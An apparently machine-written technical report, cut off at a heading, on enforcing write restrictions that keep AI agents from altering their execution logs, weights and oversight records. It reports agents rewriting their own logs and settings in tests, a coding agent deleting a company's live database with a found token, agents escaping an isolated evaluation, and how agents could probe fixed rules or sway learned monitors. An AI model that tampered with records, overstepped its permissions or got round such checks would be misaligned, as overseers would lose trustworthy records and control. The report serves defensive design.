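# Hardware-enforced write restrictions for AI logs, weights and oversight records

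## What is protected, and what it means to restrict writing

A write restriction prevents protected data from being overwritten or deleted, and is enforced outside the program that attempts the change. The magnetic tape reels that IBM introduced in the 1950s had a groove on one side, and a drive would record on a reel only if an operator had first pressed a plastic ring into the groove. Floppy disks had a notch or a sliding tab for the same purpose. In both cases, the drive blocked the write, and the software on the attached computer received an error.

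Write restrictions have a new use in protecting files from AI agents. An agent that can run commands on a computer can often also change or delete files there, by mistake or on purpose. Those files may include the record of what the agent did (its execution log), the numbers that make up its model (the weights), and the results and settings of the software that monitors it (the oversight records). Different people and programs write these three kinds of file, which are stored in different places, so each kind needs different protection.

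### The agent and the program that runs it

A language model takes in text and produces text. It can act only through an ordinary program around it, which *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, stored notes and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. If the reply asks to use a tool, for example to run a command or edit a file, the harness carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the task ends. An agent is the model and the harness together. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts a shorter definition from the developer Simon Willison, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". OpenAI's *Codex Manual* describes this loop for Codex, the company's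 coding agent, which runs on the user's own machine or in an isolated cloud environment.

Pirch and colleagues compare AI agents to operating systems. In an operating system, the kernel is the core program that grants or refuses every request for a file or a network connection. Users and their programs are untrusted, and the processor's hardware keeps them out of the kernel. In an agent, the model corresponds to the untrusted user and the harness to the kernel, but the boundary between them is mostly missing. Many of the agents they surveyed handle the model's output, run tools and access files all at one level of privilege.

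Pirch and colleagues excluded coding agents, reasoning that their makers control them more tightly. Li and colleagues studied coding agents and found no counterpart in them for 65 of 116 protection and management mechanisms from operating-system textbooks, including a tamper-proof audit trail. Most of these findings come from reading documentation and source code (the experiments covered 25 mechanisms), so they are more arguments about design than measurements.

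### Execution logs

An execution log records what an agent was told, what it wrote and which commands it issued. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes a log that contains an identifier for the session, the identifier of any parent session that started it, the names of the harness, agent and model, and a timeline of events. The events include the prompt, the agent's intermediate reasoning, each tool call with its result under a shared identifier, and the reply. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks for more, including the plans that the agent rejected. It says that developers should build the logging and that deployers, the organisations that put an agent to work, should protect the logs.

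The harness normally writes this log to ordinary files. Codex keeps its logs and sessions in a hidden directory in the user's home directory, next to its configuration and login data, according to OpenAI's *Environment variables*. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, does much the same, according to Google's *Session management*. The log is usually a text file with one entry per line, a format that *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) also describes for its own agent. These files exist mainly so that a user can interrupt a session and resume it later. Anthropic states in its Claude Code documentation that the transcripts are plain text, that the program deletes them after 30 days by default, and that "OS file permissions are the only protection".

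File permissions are a weak protection here because an operating system grants them by account. The harness runs under the account of the person who started it, and by default, so does every command it runs for the model. The harness needs permission to write to the log, so those commands have it too, even if the software has no flaws.

Researchers have confirmed the weakness in practice. Log tampering succeeded on three of the four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested, and two of the three coding agents that Li and colleagues tested could rewrite their own transcripts with permission checks switched off. Pirch and colleagues had an outsider steer the agent by chat message and counted the attack as a success if one of up to three tries worked. Li and colleagues tested whether anything blocked the action in particular product versions. Neither result shows how often agents do this unprompted.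 The choice of model seems to matter little. When Pirch and colleagues repeated the log test on two agents with four models each, the tampering succeeded in seven of the eight combinations.

When an agent controls its own log, omissions are a more serious problem than visible alterations. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) compares two possible histories. In one, an agent takes a forbidden action and leaves it out of its log; in the other, the agent never takes the action. The two logs are identical, so no check of the log alone can distinguish the two cases. A record that the agent did not write can reveal the omission. In the paper's example, an email gateway shows four messages, but the agent's log has three.

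The operating system can supply such a second record. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) stores an agent's transcript next to a log of system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. In the paper's sample, the system-call lines include a network connection and the sending of data, while the transcript lines beside them show only a file being read. A complete execution log needs both records, because the transcript can carry the user's request and the agent's stated reasons, which no system call contains.

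### Weights

Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves. The training process saves successive copies of them to files. After training, a computer running the model only has to read those files into its processors' memory. Legitimate writes to finished weights are therefore rare and planned, whereas a log constantly needs new entries.

Whether an agent can reach its own weights depends on where it works. A coding agent on a developer's laptop usually calls a model on somebody else's servers, so the weights are not on the laptop. An agent may be able to reach weights if it shares a machine with a locally hosted model, or if its developer has set it to work on the systems that train and serve models.

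### Oversight records

Oversight records are monitoring results, alerts, evaluation results and the settings that determine what is monitored. Monitoring software writes the monitoring results and alerts, the people or programs that run evaluations write the evaluation results, and administrators write the settings. An organisation can keep all of these records on separate machines, but some current coding agents can change some of them. Li and colleagues found that all three of their agents could edit their own settings files when permission checks were off, and that one product stored its reviewer's verdicts in a file that the agent could write to. They did not test whether the products then applied the changed settings.

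Records of human approval have a similar weakness. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* points out that an agent often records the approvals it receives, and that an entry saying a user clicked "confirm" is evidence only that an interface event occurred under someone's account.

### Read, append, overwrite, delete

A program can do four things to stored data. For a log with the entries e₁ to eₙ they look like this:

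| Operation | The log afterwards | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Read | e₁, …, eₙ | An investigator opens last week's log |
| Append | e₁, …, eₙ, eₙ₊₁ | The harness adds the latest command |
| Overwrite | e₁, …, e′ᵢ, …, eₙ | A program puts a different command in place of entry i |
| Delete | e₁, …, eᵢ₋₁, eᵢ₊₁, …, eₙ | A program removes entry i |

Reading data doesn't change it, but can still do harm. *Soei* (2026) found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in 16 of 45 sessions in one developer's transcripts. Which other operations to allow depends on the data. A log must accept appends and block all other changes. Finished weights only need to be read. Alerts and evaluation results need the same restrictions as a log. People must be able to overwrite monitoring settings, but the agent must not.

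On Unix-like systems, ordinary file permissions cannot allow appending to a file while forbidding overwriting, because a single write permission covers both. Permission to delete a file is set separately, on the directory that contains it. A rule against overwriting does little unless deletion is also forbidden, since a program could delete the file and create another under the same name. Append-only storage allows new entries but no change to existing ones. Linux offers this as a file attribute, and Pirch and colleagues list it among the protections that operating systems give their own logs but that agents mostly lack.

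*Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) describes a transcript whose format permits only one kind of update, adding an entry with a higher identifier than any before it. This rule keeps the record usable when a process crashes. By itself, though, it only constrains programs that follow the format, and any other program with write permission can ignore it. A write restriction needs an enforcement point, a component that receives each write request and either performs or refuses it. Li and colleagues judge such components by criteria that James Anderson set out in 1972: every request must pass through the component, the programs it governs must be unable to modify it, and it must be simple enough for someone to verify.

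Write-once storage is stricter than an append-only attribute that an administrator can switch off. It prevents anyone from changing data after the first write, either permanently, as on a recordable CD, or until a set date. A retention lock is a rule that prevents deletion before such a date.

### How a restriction is administered and decided

Somebody has to be able to set up and change a restriction. An administrator who logs in to the agent's machine and edits the logging rules there is working in-band, and an agent with enough authority on that machine can make the same edit. In out-of-band administration, people reach the component through a path that the agent's computer does not control, such as a management console on a separate network.

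Restrictions also differ in whether they rely on a trained model. A non-learned mechanism applies only fixed rules that people wrote and can inspect. Codex's default mode, for example, uses a sandbox in the kernel that blocks writes outside the project directory. A learned mechanism uses a model to judge each action, as an optional mode of Claude Code does. Li and colleagues tested monitors of this kind in both products and found them fairly dependable on easy cases. The monitors blocked every action when the judging model failed to give a usable answer, and approved 44 of 45 harmless actions when it worked. But such monitors read some text that the agent produced, so the agent can influence their verdicts in a way that it cannot influence a fixed rule about file paths. Li and colleagues did not try to exploit this, so their work does not show how much it matters in practice.

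Finally, protection can prevent an alteration or only reveal it. *Tamper-resistant* systems are built to prevent alteration. One example, so far only proposed, is the secure weight module in *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a hardware device that would hold a model's weights, do all computation with them inside an isolated casing, and accept only a minimal set of commands from outside. *Tamper-evident* systems are built so that someone can detect an alteration afterwards, usually by means of a hash, a short fingerprint computed from data that changes if the data change. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a log in which each entry is linked by hash to the one before, so a later edit breaks the chain. The system also commits each entry to an append-only store before its action runs, so no action goes ahead without a record.

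If someone removes the newest entries from a hash chain, the remaining entries still form a valid chain, so the removal can't be detected from the chain alone. Detecting it requires a witness, an independent party that has already stored the log's length and latest hash.

### A running example

This example uses invented round figures. A coding agent works in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs as software on a physical host. The agent has root privileges there, the highest level of access in an operating system, so that it can install whatever its task requires. The virtual machine's system log grows by 2,000 entries a second, each 512 bytes long. The agent's model has one trillion weights of two bytes each.

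The log therefore grows by 2,000 × 512 = 1,024,000 bytes a second, or about 88 gigabytes a day. The weights take up 10¹² × 2 bytes, or 2 terabytes, and the log passes that size after about 23 days. Five months of one developer's real agent transcripts in *Soei* came to 76 megabytes, which the log in the example reaches in 74 seconds. A transcript has an entry for each step of the agent's work, while a system log can have one for every file that any program opens.

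The rate matters because of the exposure window, the time between an event and the moment its log entry is out of the agent's reach. If entries take one second to leave the virtual machine, the latest 2,000 are always still inside it. The agent has root privileges there, so it controls the log file, its permissions, its append-only attribute and the kernel that would enforce them. An ordinary user account would give the agent no authority over the kernel, but with root, any dependable block on writes has to come from outside the virtual machine, whether from the host, a storage device or another computer. Whoever builds the protection therefore has to determine which writes can be refused whatever the agent does inside its own machine.

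## How an agent's actions differ from software faults

Computers have long had safeguards against losing data. Processors stop programs that stray into each other's memory, storage systems check data for corruption, and data centres hold several copies of important files. Engineers built most of these safeguards to handle worn-out disks, radiation and programming mistakes. When an agent deletes a file, they usually have no fault to detect, because the agent has issued a valid command from an account with permission to issue it. The computer carries it out like any other command.

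### The standard classification of faults

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out the standard vocabulary for describing how computer systems go wrong. A fault is the cause, an error is the part of the system's state that is wrong as a result, and a failure occurs when users receive the wrong service. If radiation flips a bit in a computer's memory, the flip is a fault and the resulting wrong number is an error. A failure occurs if that number appears on a customer's invoice. Many errors never cause a failure, for instance because the program overwrites the wrong number before using it.

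The taxonomy sorts faults by eight criteria, each with two options, such as whether a fault arises during development or use and whether it arises in hardware or software. These criteria allow 256 combinations, and the paper lists 31 of them as likely. The criteria that matter most for agents are whether nature or a person caused the fault, whether the person meant harm, and whether they acted deliberately.

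| Class of fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Natural | Radiation flips a bit in a stored file |
| Human-made, not malicious, not deliberate | An administrator mistypes a name and deletes the wrong directory |
| Human-made, not malicious, deliberate | An operator skips a required check to save time and does not foresee the damage |
| Human-made, malicious | An intruder deletes a log to hide a break-in |

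An agent's unwanted action most resembles an operator skipping a check. Avižienis and colleagues describe operators who break a procedure "without having realized the possibly damaging consequences", and add that people often recognise such faults only after something has failed. An agent that deletes old logs to make room on a full disk fits this description.

The fit is poorer when an agent tries to exceed its authority. The taxonomy calls anyone who does this an intruder, and intruders are malicious by definition. But an agent may try it only because the permitted way of finishing its task has failed. It then behaves as an intruder would, with no aim of causing harm. (It is also neither nature nor a person, though this matters less, since the paper allows that a system's users and administrators may be other systems.)

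Three US agencies have since defined such events without reference to malice. In October 2026, NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology), the NSA (National Security Agency) and CISA (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* as voluntary guidance, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for AI, as MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains. *Key Practices* defines an "SI control incident" as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The measures are those the operator imposed to define the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight. "Uninstructed"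 means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take the action.

The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target. One event can be both, for example when an agent breaks into another company's computers without being instructed to. But if an outsider hides instructions in a web page and the agent follows them (a prompt injection), the agencies count the agent's action as instructed.

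Some security companies object to this exclusion. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga calls it a blind spot. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* reports a related objection from the security vendor BeyondTrust, that investigators seldom know an agent's intent during an incident. This objection holds for write restrictions, because a storage device cannot determine whether a request to delete a log began with a hidden instruction, a misunderstanding or a plan. Its rule must therefore produce the same result in all three cases.

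### Byzantine faults

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) studies components that fail by sending conflicting information to different parts of a system. It presents the problem as a story in which several generals have surrounded a city and must agree, by messenger, whether to attack or retreat. Some of the generals are traitors. The loyal generals follow an agreed procedure, while the traitors "may do anything they wish". Engineers now call such faults Byzantine.

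Three generals cannot reliably agree if one is a traitor. Suppose the commander orders one lieutenant to attack, and the other lieutenant claims that the order was to retreat. The first lieutenant cannot tell whether the commander or the other lieutenant is lying. With four generals, a majority vote solves the problem. The commander sends the order to three lieutenants, and each tells the other two what he received. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two true messages out of three. If the commander is the traitor, the three lieutenants all have the same set of messages and so make the same decision.

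Coping with *m* traitors takes at least 3*m* + 1 generals, so four for one traitor and seven for two. This limit applies when traitors can alter the messages they pass on. If the generals can sign their messages so that nobody can forge them, a solution exists for any number of traitors.

The definition of a Byzantine fault covers an agent because it sets no limit on what the faulty component does. Voting, the remedy for such faults, is less helpful because it works only while fewer than a third of the components are faulty. An agent with root privileges controls every program on its machine, so if seven copies of a logging program ran there, all seven would count as faulty.

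Voting also ensures only that the loyal generals agree, and they may agree on a bad order. Lamport and colleagues note that a bad plan is hard to define precisely, and they do not try to define it. If an agent with valid authority tells four storage servers to delete a log, all four receive the same order, confirm this with each other, and delete the log.

### What ordinary safeguards depend on

Four common safeguards show how far protection against faults carries over to agents.

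- **Memory protection:** The processor checks each access to memory against permissions that the kernel has set, and blocks a program that goes outside its own area.
- **Checksums:** A storage system calculates a number from a block of data and stores it with the block. If the number no longer matches when the system reads the block, the data have changed.
- **Replication:** Several disks or machines hold the same data, so that one can fail without loss.
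- **Watchdog timers:** A timer restarts the computer unless the software resets it at regular intervals, which a program that has crashed or frozen will not do.

Memory protection, checksums, replication and watchdog timers are poorly suited to catching an agent's command because the command is valid. Memory protection works against malicious programs as well as faulty ones, as Avižienis and colleagues point out, but it can only stop unauthorized access. If the agent's account may write to a log, memory protection allows the edit. A checksum reveals data that changed outside the normal write procedure, but an agent's edit goes through that procedure and receives a new, matching checksum. A replicated system copies the edit to every machine. The software keeps running normally and resetting the watchdog timer, so the timer doesn't expire.

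The command also serves a goal, while physical faults are random. A 32-bit checksum has about 4.3 billion possible values, so random damage has roughly a one in 4.3 billion chance of producing a match. The checksum offers no protection if a program changes it along with the data. A stray memory access from a faulty program will often land somewhere forbidden, but an agent directs its command at a particular file. Replication relies on disks failing one at a time, and an agent assigned to remove an old database has reason to remove every copy. A watchdog timer helps only when software stops working, so it does not protect against an agent that is still carrying out its task.

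An agent can respond to a refusal by trying something else. Engineers often deal with a passing fault by returning the system to an earlier state and running it again, expecting that the conditions that caused the fault will not recur. Restarting a computer with a watchdog timer relies on the same assumption. If the harness resumes the same task after a restart, however, the obstacle is still there. Memory protection usually ends a faulty program at its first forbidden access, whereas the harness returns an error message to the model, which can then propose a different command. A storage system that finds a bad checksum may restore the data from a good copy, but an agent can repeat an edit that the system has reversed.

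Finally, one agent may be able to reach several safeguards at once. Replication depends on the copies failing independently. Avižienis and colleagues use the term common-mode failure for failures that follow from similar errors, usually with a shared cause, and recommend building redundant parts to separate designs so that they do not all contain the same mistake. Separate designs do little against an agent with root privileges. The agent in the running example could use the same authority to stop a software watchdog, replace stored checksums, delete local copies and change the kernel's memory permissions. Avižienis and colleagues also say in the 2004 paper that safeguards need protection from the faults that might affect them. Here, that again means placing at least one safeguard outside the virtual machine.

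### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes car rental software. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* relies on the account of the company's founder, Jer Crane. The agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found a credential that did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which a cloud provider stores a customer's data.

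The provider, Railway, lets programs manage volumes through an API, an interface that accepts commands over the network. In a file on the user's machine, the agent found an access token for the API, which works like a password for programs. This token gave access to everything in the account. The agent used it to send a single command to delete the volume, which held the live database, and Railway's system carried it out at once. According to Crane, the whole thing took nine seconds.

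When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and had not checked. This fits the facts, but a model composes such an explanation after acting, so it is weak evidence of what caused the action. The command is better documented. Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab, 2026), confirms that the request carried valid credentials and that the API treated it like any request from an automated script.

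Crane and Railway describe the backups differently. Crane wrote that the call had deleted all the volume's backups. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion extended to the backups and made them "look unavailable" in Railway's interface. Railway also stores disaster backups at another site, whether or not a customer has asked for backups, and it later recovered the data. Abdelwahab does not say which copy Railway used.

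Most ordinary safeguards would have made no difference:

| Safeguard | What it would have done |
|---|---|
| Memory protection | Nothing, because the agent sent a network request and did not touch another program's memory |
| Checksums | Nothing to prevent the deletion, and with the volume gone there would be no data to check |
| Replication | Removed the replicas too, if they followed commands to the original volume |
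| Watchdog timer | Nothing, because all the software was working |
| Backups under the same account | Little, since the deletion reached them as well |
| A request to confirm | Perhaps prompted a check, though an agent can also send the confirmation |
| A token limited to staging | Refused the command, because the live volume was outside its scope |
| A delay before deletion | Left time to recover the data, provided that somebody noticed |

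Railway already offered narrower tokens, including ones for a single project and environment, though Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process did not make the right choice obvious. People who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds, but deletion through the API was immediate.

Another customer had run into this difference earlier in the month and asked in *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, whether anyone could recover a volume deleted on 13 April. An employee replied that deletion through the API is immediate and permanent, as the documentation states, and that the 48 hours apply only to deletion through the website. So the API worked as Railway had designed it. In the taxonomy's terms, the weakness was a deliberate development fault, a design decision whose consequences became clear only later.

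After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API. Railway (2026) announced the change on 1 May as protection against "a runaway script or an overeager agent". Railway also delayed the deletion of backups. The new rule applies equally to commands from a person, a script or an agent, without anyone having to work out why they were sent.

### Why the usual arithmetic does not apply

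Engineers often combine safeguards by multiplying their failure rates. Suppose two safeguards each miss one fault in 1,000. If they fail independently, the chance that both miss the same fault is

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or one in a million.

The general formula is

P(both miss) = P(the first misses) × P(the second misses, given that the first has missed).

Independence means that the last term is still 0.001 when the first safeguard has missed. If one in ten of the first safeguard's misses has a cause that also defeats the second, the chance that both miss rises to about one in 10,000, a hundred times higher than if the safeguards were independent. If an agent that gets past the first safeguard can always switch off the second, the last term is 1 and the combined figure is one in 1,000, the same as with the first safeguard alone.

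Repeated attempts weaken protection even if the safeguards fail independently. If a safeguard fails one attempt in 1,000 and the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails at least once in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. That chance passes 50% after 693 attempts and 99% after 4,603. Two such safeguards, if independent, together miss one attempt in a million. Over 1,000 attempts, the chance that at least one gets past both is about one in 1,000, the same as for a single attempt against one safeguard.

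Agents can attempt many actions in a short time. Lebanon24 cites research by BeyondTrust in which coding agents asked to run about 1.28 million commands in four weeks in response to some 132,000 user requests, or nearly ten commands per request. Almost all of these commands may have been unrelated to protected data, so the figure shows how fast agents work rather than how often they try to get past a safeguard.

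However, neither the one in a million nor the 63% applies to a fixed rule facing an agent that varies its attempts. A fixed rule gives the same answer every time it receives the same request under the same conditions, so if it refuses a command once, it will also refuse the next 999 identical ones. A failure rate of one in 1,000 can only mean that the rule wrongly allowed one in 1,000 of the *different* requests tested. The rate therefore depends on which requests the tester chose, and the agent may choose others.

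An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that a program can request a forbidden write in 1,000 different forms, and that a rule wrongly allows exactly one of them. The chance of finding the gap depends on how the program searches:

| How the program chooses its requests | Result |
|---|---|
| Repeats one form that the rule refuses | Never finds the gap |
| Picks a form at random each time | 63% chance of finding it within 1,000 attempts |
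| Tries each form once | Certain to find it by attempt 1,000, and after about 500 on average |
| Learns enough from each refusal to rule out half of the remaining forms | Finds it in about 10 attempts |

Every row uses the same rule, so a tester would measure the same failure rate in each. If the rule has no gap, none of the four programs can get past it, however long they keep trying. The rule's protection therefore depends on whether it has any gap, and a low failure rate on a sample of requests is poor evidence that it has none. Short rules that cover every path to the data have an advantage because a person can check them in full.

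The arithmetic is still useful for hardware. A storage device that enforces a rule can suffer a random fault, and a second, separate device makes a total loss less likely. For deliberate action, Avižienis and colleagues wrote in 2004 that estimates of a system's security had no widely accepted basis in probability. One reason may be that, as in the example, the chance of a breach depends on the skill of whoever is trying.

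### Over-eager agents and adversaries

How strong the protection needs to be depends partly on what agents are doing when they cause damage. One view is that most incidents come from over-eager attempts to finish a task, and that ordinary limits on permissions would stop them. The PocketOS incident supports this view, since a narrower token would have prevented it. Darren Guccione, head of Keeper Security, told ITPro that it was "an access control failure enabled by unconstrained autonomy". According to TechRadar, Anthropic also blamed its own incidents mainly on the harness and operational mistakes. The models' instructions described an offline simulation, but the test machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with a partner.

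The recorded incidents do not show what share of them this explanation covers. TechRadar counts about 30 accounts of unauthorised actions during training or testing that four AI companies disclosed between July and October 2026, and puts the true number above 80 by its own tally. About half of the incidents affected an outside party. The article does not sort them by motive. Lebanon24 reports one laboratory's figure of six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, or about one in 23,500. This suggests such behaviour is rare in testing, but the figure excludes anything the laboratory did not notice.

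The opposing view is that designers of protections must assume an adversary. NIST, NSA and CISA advise building security controls on the expectation that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". They also recommend giving agents only the access a task needs, so they combine the two approaches. According to the summary in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they advise organisations to make sure that agents cannot interfere with monitoring or logs, to keep tamper-resistant logs with timestamps, and to preserve records of the actions that their controls rejected. Records of rejected actions are useful against an agent that varies its attempts, since a series of refused commands may be the only warning before one succeeds.

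Earlier guidance was less specific about how agents might misbehave. In May 2026, CISA (2026) announced joint advice with the NSA and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to TinyFish, a software vendor that quotes it, the advice is to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. Railway's 48-hour delay is an example of reversibility, but it would help less with an execution log, because an investigator may not notice missing entries until weeks later.

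The two views are closer than they seem, because an agent can do what an attacker does without intending harm. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation that was supposed to isolate them from the internet. OpenAI's researchers attributed the behaviour to training that had rewarded it, according to Lebanon24. A September 2026 study found that agents could alter their own logs, but did not conclude that this showed deliberate concealment. That caution is reasonable and important for anyone studying what models are like, but it matters much less to an investigator, who has lost the same log entries whatever the reason.

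Limits on permissions are cheaper and should come first. They work when the task can be done without the dangerous permission, as at PocketOS, where the agent didn't need to be able to delete live volumes. They are not enough when the task requires that permission, because removing it would stop the work as well as the damage. For example, a harness has to write to its log, and the agent in the running example needs root privileges to install software.

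For execution logs, weights and oversight records, it is therefore safer to treat the agent as an adversary, even if most agents never behave like one. Only the enforcement point has to meet this higher standard, so the agent can still install packages, edit code and make mistakes inside its virtual machine. The enforcement point has to block every forbidden write to the protected data, including requests in untested forms and requests with valid credentials.

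## Choosing where the restriction is enforced

A component that has to block every forbidden write must be safe from the agent. Security engineers worked out what this requires in the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported that no commercial system could withstand a malicious user. Manufacturers had assumed that any violation would be accidental, so "the controls that do exist are there to contain accidents or errors".

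### The reference monitor

The study's remedy was a reference monitor, a component that checks each request for data against a set of rules. The monitor must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to verify. Li and colleagues applied the same three criteria to coding agents.

A component can meet two of these requirements and still fail. A ten-line logging program may be easy to verify and may check every entry, but an agent with root privileges can replace it. A well-guarded log server doesn't protect a second copy of the log on the agent's own disk. The Linux kernel handles every program's access to files, but it has tens of millions of lines of source code, too many for anyone to verify in full.

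The third requirement reflects the limits of testing. The Air Force and others had used "tiger teams", groups of programmers who tried to break into a system to expose its flaws, and every known team had succeeded. Anderson argued that even a failed attempt would prove little, because the result depends on the team's skill. Fixing the flaws a team finds doesn't guarantee that it found them all.

Anderson also saw little chance of securing a system by adding protection after its design was finished. Most agents run on ordinary operating systems, which their users cannot redesign, but those users can still put the monitor outside the agent's machine.

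### Six places to refuse a write

In the running example, a write passes through several components before it reaches a disk. A program sends the write to the virtual machine's kernel, which turns it into commands for a simulated disk. The hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, translates these into commands for a real drive, and the drive's firmware, its built-in software, carries them out. Any of these components could block the write, and so could a separate computer or a physical device.

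File permissions and the append-only attribute require almost no money or effort. They work if the log belongs to a different account from the one that runs the agent's commands, and if the agent cannot obtain root privileges, which it already has in the running example.

Mandatory access control is stricter than ordinary permissions, which let a file's owner decide who may use it. An administrator sets the mandatory rules, and they apply to owners too. SELinux, a widely used system for Linux, can restrict even a program with root privileges. For the restriction to hold, the rules must also stop that program from loading new rules, adding code to the kernel or restarting the machine with the protection off. An agent that installs arbitrary software may need some of these abilities.

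*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) describes a related approach. Its prototype, ZTAC, confines a coding agent with the macOS kernel's sandbox. The agent can reach files, programs and the network only through a broker, a separate program that checks each request. The broker and its supporting code come to 3,164 lines, not counting tests and outside libraries. That is short enough to review, but the protection also depends on the kernel, and the paper's threat model excludes kernel flaws. An empty request takes a median of 4.0 milliseconds. At that speed, a broker that handled one request at a time would manage 250 a second, so the running example's 2,000 log entries a second would have to be sent in batches of at least eight.

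Root privileges inside a virtual machine give no control over the hypervisor. The hypervisor can therefore give the machine a read-only disk that the agent cannot make writable, unless a flaw in the hypervisor lets programs break out of the machine. *Core slicing* (Zhou, Shan and colleagues, 2023) reports that many virtual machines lose less than 5% of processor performance, but it cites a study in which memory-intensive programs lost up to 30% of processor time. An organisation that runs its agents in virtual machines already has this slowdown.

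A drive's firmware can reject writes regardless of what the attached computer sends, so the restriction would still hold if the hypervisor were taken over. This suits data that rarely change, such as finished weights. A separate machine can instead accept log entries over a network and offer no command for changing them. It must not share passwords or management tools with the agent's machine, since an agent that obtained these could log in as an administrator.

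The last option is a physical switch or a medium that can be written only once. Software cannot press the switch, but somebody has to be there to do it. Write-once discs also fill up. A 25-gigabyte Blu-ray disc would hold less than seven hours of the log in the running example.

| Enforcement point | Who can lift the restriction | What it relies on | Main cost | Against the three requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
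| File permissions and append-only attribute | Anyone with root privileges on the machine | The kernel and every program with root privileges | Almost none | Not tamper-proof if the agent has root |
| Mandatory access control | Anyone who can change the rules or the kernel | The kernel and correct rules | Writing and maintaining the rules | Checks every file request, but the kernel is too large to verify |
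| Hypervisor | The host's administrators | The hypervisor, the host and their management tools | Some processor time | Outside the agent's authority, but often large |
| Storage firmware | Anyone who can unlock the drive or replace its firmware | The manufacturer's code | A drive with this feature | Covers all writes to that drive, but buyers can seldom inspect it |
| Separate machine | Its own administrators | Its software, network connection and staff | A second machine and a short delay | Can meet all three if it does little else and shares no credentials |
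| Physical switch | A person at the device | The circuit and control of the room | Manual work for each change | Easy to verify, if there is no other path to the data |
| Write-once medium | Nobody, though someone can destroy the medium | The medium and control of the room | New media and storage space | Protects data only once they are on the medium |

Components further from the agent are harder for it to change, but they usually receive less information about each write. The kernel can identify the account, the program and the file. A drive receives only block numbers and the new contents of those blocks, so it cannot easily distinguish a new log entry from an altered one. A separate log machine avoids this trade-off because it receives complete entries and can add each to the end of the log, so it is generally the best choice for a growing log. A simpler restriction closer to the disk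 can protect finished weights.

### Hardware write blockers

A hardware write blocker sits between a computer and a disk and lets the computer read the disk without changing it. Criminal investigators use write blockers when they copy a suspect's disk, because just connecting a disk to a running computer can alter the dates on its files.

The blocker works on the commands that pass along the cable:

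1. The computer sends a command. In SCSI, a common standard for storage commands, the first byte identifies the operation. A standard read command starts with the hexadecimal number 28, for example, and the corresponding write command with 2A.
2. The blocker looks up that number in its list of permitted commands.
3. If the command is a permitted read, the blocker passes it to the disk and returns the data.
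4. If the command is a write, the blocker does not pass it on. It returns an error or, in some models, reports success and discards the data.

Reporting a blocked write as successful prevents some operating systems from stalling, but it can mislead anyone who checks the file on the same computer. The operating system may show the changed version from memory until it restarts, even though the disk still holds the original.

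A write blocker is safer with a list of permitted commands than with a list of forbidden ones. Besides ordinary writes, disks accept commands to erase blocks, reformat the disk and replace its firmware, and manufacturers add commands of their own. A blocker that refuses only forbidden commands will let through any harmful command missing from its list.

A write blocker can meet all three of Anderson's requirements because the disk has no other connection, the computer has no way to update the blocker, and the list is short enough to check. It suits finished weights and closed logs, but it would stop a live log from growing because adding an entry is also a write.

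### Why a rule on a file's name may not protect the file

People usually identify files by name when they write rules about them, for example "do not change agent.log". On most systems, a name is an entry in a directory that leads to the stored file. One file can have several names, and a name can redirect to a file elsewhere. A rule that checks only the name "agent.log" may therefore permit a write to the same file under another name.

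After a monitor approves a file name, the name can also be linked to a different file before another program looks it up. Commey proposes that the broker first find the file, decide whether the agent may use it, and confirm at the moment of use that it has reached the same file. On Unix-like systems, the broker can identify the file by its inode number, an internal number that does not depend on the name.

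Commey tested ZTAC against 74 attacks and checked whether each had achieved its goal, without relying on the broker's own reports. The only two that succeeded sent out secret data, so no attack succeeded in changing protected files. The broker held another 14 for a person to review. An allowlist combined with an ordinary command sandbox let 56 succeed. This is good evidence for checking the file itself, though Commey designed both the system and the tests, so other attackers might do better.

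Protecting only the inode has the opposite weakness, because a program can leave the original file intact and give its name to a new one. A sound rule must cover both the stored file and the directory entry that points to it. A log machine can avoid the problem by never letting the agent choose a file name.

### Fixed rules and trained models

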